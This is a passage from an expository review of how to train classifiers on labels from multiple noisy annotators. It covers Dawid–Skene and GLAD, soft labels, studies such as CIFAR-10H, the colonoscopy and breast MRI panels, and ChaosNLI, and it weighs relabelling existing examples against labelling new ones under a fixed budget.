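An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 99.8% of the time when an example's ease, b, is 3, but only 62% of the time when b is 0.25. An annotator with a negative ability is wrong more often than right. The expectation step works as in Dawid–Skene. The maximisation step has no simple formula, so the computer searches for the abilities and ease values that best fit the current class probabilities. GLAD estimates the ease of each example only from its votes, not its features, so the estimate is rough when an example has few votes.

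### Neural networks as annotators

Cheng and colleagues wanted to compare these methods on a large image collection, but few collections keep each annotator's labels. They note that even the creators of ImageNet, one of the best-known collections, no longer have them. They therefore simulated annotators for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, such as cats and trucks.

Cheng and colleagues simulated annotators with a trained neural network. Its last layer scores each class with a weighted sum of features from the earlier layers. They multiplied the scores by a constant, converted them to probabilities, and drew each annotator's label from those probabilities. With a large constant, an annotator nearly always picks the highest-scoring class, and with a constant near zero, the annotator guesses. They measured skill by the probability of the most likely class on the median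 image. This was 0.105 in one comparison, barely above the 0.1 for guessing, and 0.42 in another.

Over 20 trials, the classifier trained on all the separate labels had the lowest test error. Dawid–Skene and GLAD did better than majority voting when they supplied hard labels, and better still when they supplied soft ones.

The simulations' design favours training on every label separately. The classifiers used the same features as the simulated annotators, so a linear model could match the annotators' probabilities exactly. In theory, keeping every label is recommended when such a match is possible. Dawid–Skene and GLAD treat each label as a corrupted copy of a true class. As independent labels accumulate, the soft labels from these methods tend towards certainty, even for an ambiguous image. They therefore keep some of the annotators' uncertainty, but less than the separate labels do.

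All the annotators in a given run also had the same skill, so there were no more reliable annotators to identify. Dawid–Skene's advantage over majority voting probably came from learning which classes the network tends to confuse. A panel with a few experts and many guessers would have been a better test of these methods' intended use. The experiment also didn't include a classifier trained on one gold label per image, so it compares ways of using noisy labels with each other but not with training on true labels.

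### Soft labels that are slightly wrong

*Learning with Confidence* first simulates soft labels that exactly equal the class probabilities, as the vote shares of an unlimited panel of independent readers would. The task is to estimate the centre of each of two bell curves. With hard labels, which here are the true classes, the estimate is the average of the examples in a class. With soft labels, it is the average of all the examples, weighted by their probability of belonging to that class.

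The soft labels gave better estimates at every sample size from 4 to 10,000, especially when examples were few or one class was rare. With equal classes, a large-sample calculation gives a reduction in mean squared error of about 36%, so a perfect soft label is worth 1.6 gold labels. The gain is modest because better labels don't reduce the scatter of the features around the centre of their class. Logistic regression, by contrast, could recover its coefficients exactly from a few perfect soft labels.

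The second simulation added a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each soft label, clipped the result to between 0 and 1, and left the hard labels correct. Beyond a certain sample size, the hard labels gave better estimates, and their advantage in large samples was greatest when one class was rare. *Learning with Confidence* explains this by arguing that many hard labels together can convey the same information as one soft label.

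A more specific explanation is that probabilities are cut off at zero, so an example that almost certainly doesn't belong to the rare class can have its probability raised but hardly lowered. The average increase is about 0.04. If the class makes up 1% of the sample, these increases add more than three times the total weight the class should have. They pull its estimated centre towards the other class, and a larger sample doesn't correct this.

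The same work also tested soft labels on 17 data sets with real features. A model fitted to each data set supplied new true classes. The program then hid some of the features and filled them in 1,000 times with randomly sampled values. The soft labels recorded how often each class came up, so they express the uncertainty caused by missing relevant features, such as the lesion's location in the colonoscopy study. The hard labels were the most probable classes, so they resemble the majority vote of a very large panel rather than gold labels.

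Among methods that averaged several classifiers, the best one using exact soft labels did significantly better than its hard-label counterpart for three of the four types of classifier tested, and the difference was unclear for the fourth. With logistic regression, even training on one label drawn at random from each soft label, equivalent to a single independent reading, worked better than training on the most probable class. The main measure was how often a classifier scores a positive example above a negative one. That depends partly on telling fairly likely cases from very likely ones, and keeping only the most probable class discards this distinction. With decision trees, however, the single random label was among the worst choices.

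Uniform noise hurt methods that used soft labels more than those that used hard ones. The program simulated this noise by shifting part of each soft label's probability to the other classes, which makes the probabilities more equal but usually leaves the most probable class unchanged. When the features left little uncertainty and the noise was strong, the hard-label methods that averaged several classifiers did as well as the soft-label methods or slightly better.

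### Errors written into the program

All these experiments generate labels from the model being tested or a similar one. Ahfock and McLachlan, like Wu and Liang, draw votes from the same model they used to derive their formula. In that model the votes average τ, so in large samples noisy labels can't be worth less than gold ones. Cheng and colleagues use annotators whose answers a linear classifier can reproduce. *Learning with Confidence* is the least circular, since its classifiers need not match the process that generates the labels and its annotators can be miscalibrated. But even there, the errors are distortions of a correct probability, and the program sets their form.

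None of these programs includes a panel that misjudges one type of lesion, as real clinicians might. The largest gains occur only when annotators hardly ever share a mistake. An α0 of 1000 means a conditional correlation of 0.001 between two annotators' votes, whereas Ahfock and McLachlan's estimate of α0 for the colonoscopy clinicians was a little over 5. The formula gives 100 annotators an efficiency of 5.7 when α0 is 5, compared with 91 when it is 1000.

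## Experiments with real annotators

Ahfock and McLachlan had to program the annotators' errors in their simulations, but they also fitted their model to real votes from the seven clinicians who classified the 76 colonoscopy videos. The fitted model estimates how much these clinicians tended to make the same mistakes, and therefore how useful their votes might be for training a classifier.

### The colonoscopy panel

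Ahfock and McLachlan kept five of the 698 variables describing each lesion, using a selection method that builds a classifier from a few variables. They estimated each lesion's probability of malignancy by logistic regression, held these probabilities fixed, and found the overdispersion parameter α0 that made the votes most likely. The estimate of α0 was 5.47 (95% interval 3.3 to 11.7) when the probabilities were estimated from the ground-truth labels, which came from histology and expert inspection of the images, and 5.17 (2.9 to 10.4) when they were estimated from the votes themselves. The intervals come from repeating the calculation on 500 resampled data sets.

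With an α0 of 5.2 to 5.5, the efficiency formula gives the seven votes on a lesion a value of about 3.6 gold labels. The votes on 76 lesions would then be as useful as biopsies of about 270 lesions. An eighth clinician would add only 0.2 gold labels per lesion, and an unlimited number of clinicians would bring the total to about 6.3. Across the two intervals for α0, the value ranges from 2.8 to 4.7 gold labels for seven clinicians and from 3.9 to 12.7 for an unlimited number.

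These values are predictions. Ahfock and McLachlan fitted a logistic regression to each kind of label, but they only checked how well their model describes the votes and did not compare the two classifiers' error rates. Seventy-six lesions would probably have been too few for a reliable comparison. If the lesions resembled the texture example but had five features, the large-sample formula would give an excess error of about 1.8 percentage points after training on biopsies and 0.5 after training on the votes, a difference of about one lesion in 76.

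The model describes the votes reasonably well. Lesions with more malignant votes had higher estimated probabilities of malignancy, and most vote counts fell within the range the model predicts. The exceptions were lesions with a high estimated probability of malignancy whose malignant vote counts fell below this range.

The estimate of α0 depends on the five variables as well as on the clinicians, who watched a whole video and could agree about details that the variables leave out. Choosing five variables out of 698 with so few lesions also tends to make the estimated probabilities too extreme. The votes are then more scattered around the estimated probabilities than around the true ones, which makes the estimate of α0 too small.

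The panel also seems not to fit the model's assumptions. The model assumes that all annotators are equally skilled, but Mesejo and colleagues recruited both beginners with at most four years of colonoscopy experience and experts with at least eight. The seven clinicians unanimously called 32 lesions malignant and four benign, although 21 lesions were benign. Benign lesions may be harder to recognise on video. But if the clinicians leaned towards calling lesions malignant, their votes did not average τ, and the formula overstates the value of those votes.

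### Biopsies against radiologists

A direct comparison needs both kinds of label for the same cases, and a test that uses the ground truth. In *Learning from Crowds* (2010), Raykar, Yu and colleagues made this comparison with 75 breast lesions seen on MRI scans. Biopsies had shown that 28 were malignant. Four radiologists rated every lesion from 1 (negative) to 5 (highly suggestive of malignancy), and a rating of 4 or 5 counted as a vote for malignant. The classifiers used eight measurements of each lesion's form.

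One classifier was trained on the biopsy results, another on the radiologists' majority vote, and a third as part of a joint model that adds a classifier to Dawid and Skene's method. In each round, the joint model uses its classifier's predictions to help estimate which lesions are malignant, then trains the classifier on those estimates.

Raykar and colleagues scored each lesion with a classifier trained on the other 74. They evaluated these scores by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen malignant lesion scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one.

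| Training labels | AUC |
|---|---|
| Biopsy | 0.909 |
| Four radiologists, joint model | 0.879 |
| Four radiologists, majority vote | 0.828 |

Here the classifier trained on biopsies had the highest AUC. If the radiologists had been independent readers of the eight features, even their majority vote should have been more useful for training than one biopsy. Chance may explain part of the gap, since with so few lesions each AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.04 to 0.05. These errors partly cancel when the classifiers are compared, because all three scored the same lesions, but the difference between the biopsy-trained classifier and the joint model is still too small to interpret.

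The radiologists' mistakes also leaned toward calling lesions benign. On the five-point scale, their majority rating put eight of the 28 malignant lesions in the "benign" or "probably benign" categories. But a general reluctance to call lesions malignant can't explain the lower AUC, because it would lower every score by the same amount and leave the order of the lesions unchanged. If the loss is real, the votes must have caused the classifier to weight features incorrectly.

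The study does not test an ordinary logistic regression on all four labels kept separate, the method that should in theory gain the most. The joint model treats each label as a corrupted copy of the true class, so under that assumption the radiologists' labels could at best equal the biopsies. Raykar and colleagues also ran a version in which the assumption held by design, with 2,115 regions from mammograms and five simulated radiologists who reported the biopsy result with errors. The joint model reached an AUC of 0.913 in that version, compared with 0.915 for training on the biopsies.

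### When the gold labels are opinions too

Two years earlier, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) had asked in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* whether cheap labels could replace experts' labels. They used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to have 100 news headlines rated for six emotions and for overall positive or negative tone. They collected ten ratings per headline for each emotion and for tone, and the 7,000 ratings cost two dollars. They found that for recognising emotions, training on non-experts' labels can be as effective as training on experts'.

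The gold labels in this comparison were the ratings of six experts, who often disagreed. One expert's ratings had an average correlation of 0.58 with the mean of the other five across the emotions, and 0.46 for anger. A single non-expert's average correlation was 0.42, but the mean of four non-experts matched one expert overall. Matching an expert took two non-experts for anger, disgust and sadness and nine for surprise, while ten were slightly too few for fear.

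No test comparable to a biopsy can establish how sad a headline is, so the study compares two panels of readers and can't show how useful a true label would have been. Its finding is easy to reconcile with the radiologists' result because the study's "gold" labels contain the same kind of noise as the cheap ones, and averaging reduces that noise in both.

Expert labels can also be plainly wrong. In another of Snow and colleagues' tasks, workers decided which sense of the word "president" a passage used, and their majority vote matched the gold label for 176 of 177 passages. The exception was a passage about the Egyptian president, where the gold label was the "head of a company" sense and nine of the ten workers disagreed with it.

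### Fifty judgements per image

In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) studied the question with neural networks. They asked 2,571 people to each sort 200 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images into the data set's ten classes, which gave about 51 judgements per image. The 511,400 judgements make up a data set called CIFAR-10H, in which an image's soft label is the share of people who chose each class.

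They trained eight kinds of network on these soft labels and, for comparison, on the usual single labels. The training used CIFAR-10's test images, so they tested the networks on its 50,000 training images. They also tested them on several image sets that were increasingly unlike the training data. In the set least like the training data, a gazelle counted as a deer and a zebra as a horse.

Besides accuracy, they measured cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the labelled class. Confident mistakes raise it the most.

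| Test images | Training labels | Accuracy | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Single | 83.5% | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Soft | 84.5% | 0.5 |
| Most distant set | Single | 49.4% | 2.9 |
| Most distant set | Soft | 51.4% | 1.8 |

Soft labels helped every network on every test set. The gain in accuracy was small considering that it took 51 judgements per image, but the networks' probabilities improved much more. Networks trained on soft labels were far less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

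Any method that makes a network less certain might also bring its predictions closer to human labels. To test this, Peterson and colleagues took networks already trained on CIFAR-10 and trained them further on different kinds of label. The alternatives included mixup, which blends pairs of images along with their labels, and giving every image in a class the same soft label. For PyramidNet, one of the networks, cross-entropy against the human labels was 0.51 with single labels, 0.49 with mixup, 0.36 with one soft label per class, and 0.28 with each image's own soft label. People's doubts about individual images therefore helped the network predict how people would disagree about other images.

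Scoring the same network against CIFAR-10's original labels changed the order. Training on single labels or with mixup then gave the lowest cross-entropy, 0.11, compared with 0.13 for training on each image's own soft label. Most of these images are easy, so a network that spreads its probability over several classes scores slightly worse when only one class counts as correct. On two newer sets of similar images, however, training on soft labels gave better results than training on single labels, even with one correct class per image.

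Those definite answers also come from people, the creators of the image collections, so higher accuracy means closer agreement with an earlier human decision. This hardly matters for a clear picture of a truck but matters more for the blurred images on which soft and single labels differ most.

### Separate labels against majority votes

Cheng and colleagues tested their theory of voting on CIFAR-10H and a smaller collection, BlueBirds. BlueBirds contains 108 photographs of two similar species, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak. Each photograph has labels from 39 Mechanical Turk workers. They used a pretrained neural network to convert the photographs into features, which they reduced to 25. They then trained one logistic regression on all the labels and another on the majority vote, using labels from 1 to 35 workers, and repeated the experiment 100 times.

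Both classifiers made fewer errors as the number of workers grew, but the one trained on all the labels did better, and its probabilities were closer to the actual share of workers who chose each label.

The small number of photographs may have added to the advantage of using all the individual labels. With 26 coefficients to estimate from about 97 photographs, some boundary may separate the majority votes perfectly, in which case logistic regression has no finite solution. Conflicting labels on the same photograph prevent this.

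For CIFAR-10H, Cheng and colleagues turned the task into ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether an image shows a cat. On the full set, the two methods hardly differed. More than 80% of the images had unanimous labels, so taking a vote discarded nothing for those images. They then kept only the 441 images on which no more than 90% of people gave the same answer. On these, the classifier trained on all the labels again had the lower error.

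The theory predicts that voting loses relatively more on clear-cut problems. The small difference on the full set is consistent with this, because both classifiers have little excess error on an easy set, and even a large ratio between two small excess errors is a small difference. For a project whose images resemble CIFAR-10, keeping every label will help mainly on the few images that annotators disagree about.

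In both experiments, Cheng and colleagues scored each prediction by the share of workers who disagreed with it, not against ground truth. If 70% of workers mistake the grosbeak in a photograph for a bunting, a classifier that also calls it a bunting has an error of 30% on that photograph, while one that names the right species has an error of 70%. This scoring makes no difference on average if workers' answers average τ, but if workers share a misconception about some kinds of grosbeak, a classifier scores better by learning it. The experiments therefore show that separate labels are better than votes for predicting what people will answer, which is the same as predicting the species only if people don't share such misconceptions.

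### How soon extra annotators stop helping

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, varied the number of annotators over a wider range. The dataset, ChaosNLI, has 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli drew between 3 and 100 of these labels for each of 2,179 training pairs, turned them into soft labels, and trained a language model on them. Kohli also trained the same model on the majority answer alone.

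One measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities equal the shares of people giving each answer. If people split 62%, 25% and 13%, the divergence is about 0.01 for a prediction of 70%, 20% and 10%, and 0.28 for an overconfident prediction of 90%, 7% and 3%. The other measure was whether the model is most uncertain about the pairs that divide people most, which Kohli calculated as the correlation between the spread of the model's probabilities and the spread of the human answers.

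The table shows how much of the improvement from majority answers to 100-person soft labels each panel size achieved.

| Annotators per pair | KL divergence | Finding the ambiguous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

Soft labels from three people did better than the majority answer of a large panel, as voting theory would suggest. Their average divergence was 0.154, well below the 0.232 for the majority answer.

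The two measures improve at different rates because KL divergence depends mostly on the share of the most popular answer, which a few annotators can estimate roughly. But telling mildly ambiguous pairs from clear ones requires seeing the minority answer. If people split 90 to 10 between two answers, three annotators will all agree 73% of the time, ten will 35% of the time, and twenty will 12% of the time.

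Training on soft labels barely changed accuracy. In the main comparison, the model trained on 100-person soft labels gave the most popular answer for 77.8% of test pairs, and the one trained on majority answers did so for 76.9%, a difference that could easily be chance. The case for soft labels in this experiment therefore rests on the model's probabilities, and a project that needs only the most popular answer would have gained little from using them.

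Kohli also tried label smoothing, which takes a fixed amount of probability from the majority answer and spreads it evenly over all the answers. It needs no extra annotation. Its best KL divergence was 0.175, compared with 0.226 for unsmoothed majority answers and 0.136 for soft labels. But smoothing did not help the model find the ambiguous pairs, because it adds the same uncertainty to every pair. The correlation stayed between 0.45 and 0.49 whatever the amount of smoothing, about the same as without it, while soft labels raised it to 0.64.

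A model trained and tested on the same people's answers might learn only those people's habits. To check this, Kohli built soft labels from 80 of the annotators and tested against the other 20. The correlation was 0.58 with soft labels and 0.42 with the best label smoothing, so the advantage remained. This test can't detect a misreading that most people share, because both groups would make it. That may be acceptable for sentence pairs, where the model should arguably predict how people understand a sentence, but it would be less acceptable for colonoscopy videos.

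The numbers of annotators in the table may not carry over to other tasks. In a set of 990 conversations that people had rated as safe or unsafe, labels from three annotators gave 90% of the improvement in KL divergence and 62% of the improvement in finding ambiguous cases. The gap between the two measures was similar to the one in the table, but the percentages themselves were different. The figures are also somewhat optimistic for a real project, because Kohli always used all 100 labels per pair in the validation set that determined when to stop training.

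### Corrected labels or less overconfidence

Collecting more labels for an image can correct its most likely class and also record doubt about that class. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) point out that Peterson and colleagues did not separate the two effects. Pavlovic and colleagues separated them by also training a network on the new majority vote. Any gain from replacing the original label with the new majority vote comes from correction, and any further gain from using the soft label comes from the recorded doubt.

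Pavlovic and colleagues recruited 480 people to relabel part of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and part of Ambiguous-MNIST, whose images a neural network produced by blending two digits. About six people judged each image. For each of the ten digits, they answered whether the image showed it or said they were unsure. The researchers then trained each of three small networks six times on each kind of label.

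On MNIST, the new majority label differed from the original for about 3% of images, and switching to it barely changed accuracy. Soft labels added 0.9 to 4.9 percentage points on images that divided the readers. On the blended digits, the majority label differed from the original for about a third of images. Correcting these labels added 9 to 15 points on images where the readers were unanimous, and soft labels added another 4 to 7.

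The effect on the networks' probabilities was larger. LeNet was the most accurate of the three networks. On disputed MNIST images, the KL divergence between the readers' answers and its predictions was 2.21 after training on the original labels, 1.66 after training on the majority vote, and 0.67 after training on soft labels. On images where the readers were unanimous, it was about 0.18 in all three cases. So soft labels made the network less confident where readers disagreed and barely changed its confidence elsewhere. Training on soft labels also made results vary less between runs.

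Pavlovic and colleagues conclude that human soft labels act mainly as a regulariser, which keeps a model from fitting its training labels too closely. Six labels per image were enough to have this effect. That is consistent with Kohli's results, in which labels from five to ten annotators gave 85% to 91% of the possible improvement in KL divergence.

The blended digits also show how much a result can depend on who labeled the test set. Their original labels came from another neural network's predictions. LeNet's accuracy on the images the readers disagreed about was as follows.

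| Training labels | Tested on the network's labels | Tested on the readers' majority |
|---|---|---|
| From the network | 88.0% | 56.3% |
| Readers' soft labels | 59.4% | 65.1% |

On each test set, the classifier trained on the same kind of label does best. Nobody wrote these digits, so they have no true classes to test the classifiers against.

Ordinary MNIST digits have a gold label, because each writer set out to write a particular digit and the original label records which. This label serves the same purpose as the biopsy. The readers saw only the image, as in the independent-reading account. Classifiers trained on gold labels can therefore be compared with classifiers trained on readers' labels, with both tested against gold labels. The table gives accuracy on the MNIST images that the readers disagreed about, counting an answer as correct if it names the digit the writer intended.

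| Network | Trained on the writer's digit | Trained on the readers' majority | Trained on the readers' soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 56.6% | 58.0% | 58.9% |
| Two hidden layers | 57.9% | 56.4% | 60.2% |
| LeNet | 72.5% | 69.8% | 73.7% |

All three networks did better with the readers' soft labels than with the gold labels, by 1.2 to 2.3 percentage points. They also did better by 1.0 to 1.7 points on images where the readers were unanimous. The soft label for those images is the same as the writer's digit, so the networks must have learned something from the disputed images that helped with the clear ones. The differences are about as large as the variation between training runs, and they don't show how many gold labels would be as useful as the six readers' labels. They also don't show whether the readers supplied information about the digits or only regularized the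 networks, since label smoothing might have produced some of the same gain. But the same readers' majority vote did worse than the writer's digit with two of the three networks, so the advantage of the readers' labels depended on keeping the disagreements.

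## Fixed budgets: more labels per example or more examples

Most comparisons so far add labels to a fixed set of examples without accounting for the cost of the labels. A hospital that pays clinicians for each opinion has to choose between getting a first opinion on a new video and a second opinion on a video that already has one. It may also be able to pay for a biopsy. The best choice depends on what causes the clinicians' errors and how much each unlabeled example costs.

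### Annotators who err on hard cases

Suppose that a budget pays for B labels, unlabelled examples are free, and each chosen example gets m labels. The project can then label B/m examples. Under difficulty-driven noise, each of them is worth m(1 + α0)/(m + α0) gold labels by the efficiency formula, so the whole data set is worth

B(1 + α0) / (m + α0)

gold labels. This falls as m grows, so one label per example is best. A second opinion on the same lesion partly repeats the first, while an opinion on a new lesion does not. (The calculations in this subsection and the next apply the earlier formulas to budgets and do not come from the papers cited.)

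Examples are rarely free, however. Someone has to perform the colonoscopy, obtain consent and prepare the video. If an example costs as much as c labels, an example with m labels costs c + m, and the budget buys B/(c + m) of them. The data set is then worth

B · m(1 + α0) / [(c + m)(m + α0)]

gold labels. Dividing the top and bottom by m leaves m only in the denominator, which becomes m + c + α0 + cα0/m. This is smallest at

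m = √(α0 c).

For the colonoscopy clinicians, α0 was about 5.3. If adding a lesion costs as much as ten opinions, the best number of opinions per lesion is √53, or about seven. The table shows what a budget of 1,700 labels would buy.

| Labels per lesion | Gold-label value, free lesions | Lesions affordable at 10 labels each | Gold-label value at that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,700 | 155 | 155 |
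| 3 | 1,290 | 131 | 298 |
| 7 | 871 | 100 | 359 |
| 15 | 528 | 68 | 317 |
| 30 | 303 | 42 | 227 |

The exact number of opinions per lesion matters little near the optimum. Five to ten opinions give at least 96% of the best value, but a single opinion gives less than half. The best number grows with the square root of the cost of a lesion, so it only doubles when a lesion costs four times as much.

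At this cost per lesion, using only biopsies would be worse than collecting clinicians' opinions, even if the biopsies were free. The budget would cover 170 lesions and so provide 170 gold labels, while seven opinions on each of 100 lesions are worth 359 gold labels. This holds only if the clinicians' votes average τ.

### Errors that strike every case alike

Under uniform noise, a gold label is worth a higher price than a noisy one. If examples are free and the flip rate is 20%, a noisy label on the boundary carries 0.36 of the information in a gold label, so a gold label there is worth buying if it costs less than about 2.8 times as much as a noisy one. For an easy example with τ = 0.95, the limit is about 10 times. Averaged over the texture example, the limit for locating the boundary is 3.6 times.

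Gold labels on easy examples are worth a higher price only relative to noisy labels on the same examples. They still improve the classifier only slightly, so a project that can choose which examples to label should start with those near the decision boundary.

Repeating labels is usually wasteful here too if examples are free. In the texture example, one label on each of three lesions is worth 0.82 of a gold label, while three labels on one lesion are worth 0.60. But the difference shrinks as annotators get worse. With a flip rate of 40%, the values are nearly equal, at 0.085 and 0.082, because each label carries so little information that the second and third labels on a lesion hardly overlap with the first.

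Even a small cost per lesion can make it better to buy three labels for each lesion than one. At a flip rate of 20%, this happens once a lesion costs more than about 0.7 times as much as a label. At 40%, a lesion only has to cost a twentieth as much as a label.

These figures assume that the analyst knows the flip rate and uses every label with the corrected likelihood. Many learning algorithms use neither the flip rate nor the corrected likelihood. A decision tree that splits until it fits every training label will make wrong predictions in a small region around each wrong label, because it does not average that label with its neighbours. Collecting several labels per example helps such an algorithm by correcting wrong labels before training starts.

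### Early studies of relabelling

*Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) examined when repeated labels are worth paying for, soon after online marketplaces had made small labelling tasks cheap. It found that when unlabelled data was not free to process, even labelling every example several times could bring a considerable advantage, and that repeating labels only for carefully chosen examples was generally better still. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) reports that, in those experiments, many labels per example also beat single labels on more examples for certain decision-tree learners when the labels were very noisy.

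Christopher Lin, Mausam and Daniel Weld argued against relabelling by default in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)* (2014). They found that classifiers were often more accurate when trained on one noisy label per example, but that relabelling can be worthwhile depending on the classifier's flexibility, the workers' accuracy and the size of the budget. Flexibility plausibly matters for the same reason as in the decision-tree example, and accuracy because weak labels overlap so little in the information they carry.

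Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, similarly found that the noisier the labels, the more it helped to collect fresh labels for old examples instead of labelling new ones. They tested this by adding controlled errors to the labels of the MNIST digits. Their work started from a poker problem in which a program learns to compare two hands from the results of games. These results are noisy because they also depend on cards that are still hidden, so the stronger hand sometimes loses.

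The original poker problem and the altered digits involve different kinds of error. When the stronger hand loses a game, the result is still a fair draw from that hand's probability of winning, so logistic regression with the right features could learn from single games. An artificial error on a clear digit gives no information about the digit's appearance. Repeated labelling can remove the error, which helps a network that would otherwise memorise it.

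Object detection gives another reason to be selective about repeating labels. In *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?*, Tschirschwitz, Benz and colleagues (2023) found that real repeated labels helped only in some cases, depending on the complexity of the data, the consistency of the annotators and the budget. One of their data sets has 15,000 chest X-rays, each marked by three radiologists. The radiologists' agreement was 0.79 over all images but only 0.29 on those where at least one had marked an abnormality, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the repeated readings therefore went to images that everyone agreed had nothing to mark.

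### Judging workers from single labels

Repeated labels also show which workers are reliable. With only one label per example, Dawid and Skene's method has no agreement between workers to measure, so it treats every worker as perfect. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, solved this problem by comparing each worker's labels with the classifier's predictions.

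Their algorithm first trains a network on the noisy labels and uses it to predict the class of every training example. It treats those predictions as the truth and counts each worker's errors to build that worker's confusion matrix. It then uses these matrices and the observed labels to calculate the probability of each class for every example. Finally, it trains the network again, weighting the loss for each possible class by that probability. Two rounds of training were enough in their experiments.

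Suppose the first network gets 60% of its training images right in a ten-class problem. A worker who is always right will agree with it about 60% of the time, and a worker who guesses at random will agree about 10% of the time. With several hundred labels from each worker, the algorithm can easily tell them apart, even though no two workers have seen the same image. A network that had memorised its training labels would agree with every worker, so the method needs a first network that resists fitting wrong labels.

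Khetan and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the classifier's excess error. For two equally common classes, identical workers and a fixed number of labels in total, the bound is proportional to

√r / (1 − 2β),

where r is the number of labels per example and β is the average probability that those labels leave on the wrong class. More labels per example raise the numerator, because the project covers fewer examples, but they also lower β. For workers who are right 80% of the time, the expression is 2.78 with one label and 2.62 with three, so three are better. At 90% it is 1.56 with one and 1.93 with three. Khetan and colleagues put the threshold at 82.5%, above which one label per example minimises the bound.

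The threshold marks where an upper bound changes, and the actual error may behave differently, so it isn't a rule for real projects. In the texture example, single labels with free examples were still slightly better even when workers were right only 60% of the time. In Khetan and colleagues' experiments, single labels also remained best for workers far below the threshold.

One of those experiments used CIFAR-10 with 100 simulated workers. About a fifth were always right and the rest guessed, so 72% of the labels were wrong on average. With the budget fixed, the new algorithm did best with one label per image. A classifier trained on Dawid–Skene estimates improved as labels per image rose from one to five, because Dawid–Skene needed repeated labels to identify the good workers. Whether repeated labels help can therefore depend on the algorithm, even with the same workers and images.

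With a budget of 1.2 million ImageNet labels from 1,000 simulated workers, Khetan and colleagues compared one label on each of 1.2 million images with up to nine labels on each of about 133,000. The new algorithm again had its lowest error with one label per image. The simulated workers' errors depended on an image's true class but not on how hard the individual image was to label.

Real workers' errors may not follow that pattern, so the MS-COCO results are more informative. MS-COCO is a collection of everyday photographs, and its creators kept the workers' original answers about which of 80 kinds of object each photograph contained. Khetan and colleagues trained on 35,000 photographs with about nine workers' answers each. They scored classifiers by F1, which is high only if a classifier finds most of the objects present and reports few that are absent.

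| Training labels | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.433 |
| Dawid–Skene estimates | 0.447 |
| New algorithm | 0.451 |
| Ground truth | 0.512 |

A classifier trained on nine answers per photograph did worse than one trained on a single ground-truth label. Combining the answers in a better way than majority vote closed only about a quarter of the gap between majority vote and the ground truth. The ground truth is the finished MS-COCO annotation, which also supplied the test labels, so the comparison favours it somewhat. With the budget fixed at 35,000 answers, Khetan and colleagues again got the best results from one answer per photograph.

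### Twelve thousand annotations

In *Clean or Annotate*, Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) tested the trade-off on language tasks, with a budget of 12,000 annotations per task. They drew the annotations from labels people had given, so the errors were real. One plan used a single label for each of 12,000 examples, and another used three labels for each of 4,000 examples and trained on the majority vote.

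A third plan was to buy one label for each of 10,000 examples, train a first model on them, and then buy two more labels for each of the 1,000 examples whose labels were hardest for the model to fit. Picking those examples by training loss, measured just before the model started to memorise wrong labels, worked best. The table gives scores for two of the tasks, averaged over three models of very different sizes.

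| Training data | Detecting offensive statements | Judging whether one sentence follows from another |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 examples, majority of three | 80.4 | 56.9 |
| 12,000 examples, one label each | 81.5 | 58.7 |
| 10,000 examples, 1,000 of them relabelled | 81.6 | 59.1 |
| 12,000 single labels with a noise-correcting layer | 81.8 | 59.2 |
| 12,000 gold labels, ignoring the budget | 82.0 | 59.6 |

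Majority voting performed worst for every model and task. Single labels came close to gold labels, which raised the scores by only 0.5 and 0.9 points. Gold labels for these tasks often came from a vote of three to five annotators, so at that rate 12,000 of them would have required at least 36,000 annotations.

Majority voting does worse partly because it discards information, and Chen and colleagues did not train on the three labels separately. If their annotators resembled the colonoscopy clinicians, with α0 = 5.3, the 12,000 separate labels on 4,000 examples would be worth about 9,100 gold labels, compared with 12,000 for single labels. Labeling more examples would still be better, but by a smaller margin.

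Relabelling suspicious examples improved results only slightly in these two tasks, and a layer that models annotators' errors during training did slightly better without repeated labels. The practical advantage of relabelling is that it leaves the final model unchanged and needs no assumption about how annotators confuse the classes.

### Choosing which examples to relabel

Active learning chooses the unlabelled examples that should teach the classifier the most, often those close to its decision boundary. Lin, Mausam and Weld pointed out in *Re-Active Learning* that traditional versions assume one annotator and never ask for a second label. They proposed letting the algorithm choose between relabelling an old example and labelling a new one. Their approach retrains the classifier to predict how much a label would help, which is impractical for large models. Chen and colleagues estimated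 that retraining a large language model for each of 12,000 annotations would take more than 30 years.

In *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, Forhad and Shi (2026) use a rule that takes less computation. They pass the network's features to a second classifier and relabel examples that lie close to its boundary or whose labels conflict with those of similar examples. In simulations with 30% of labels wrong, this worked better than spending the whole budget on new examples for all four image collections they tried. On MNIST with errors between similar digits, such as 7 and 1, the final accuracy was 84.9% with this rule, 74.2% with random relabelling and 70.1% with no relabelling. With 10% of labels wrong, the choice of relabelling method made little difference.

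Forhad and Shi's results depend on an expert's repeated answers about the same example being independent. They argue that asking the same expert again is equivalent to asking another annotator, and their simulated annotator does make an independent error each time. But a real expert who has misread a lesion may well misread it again.

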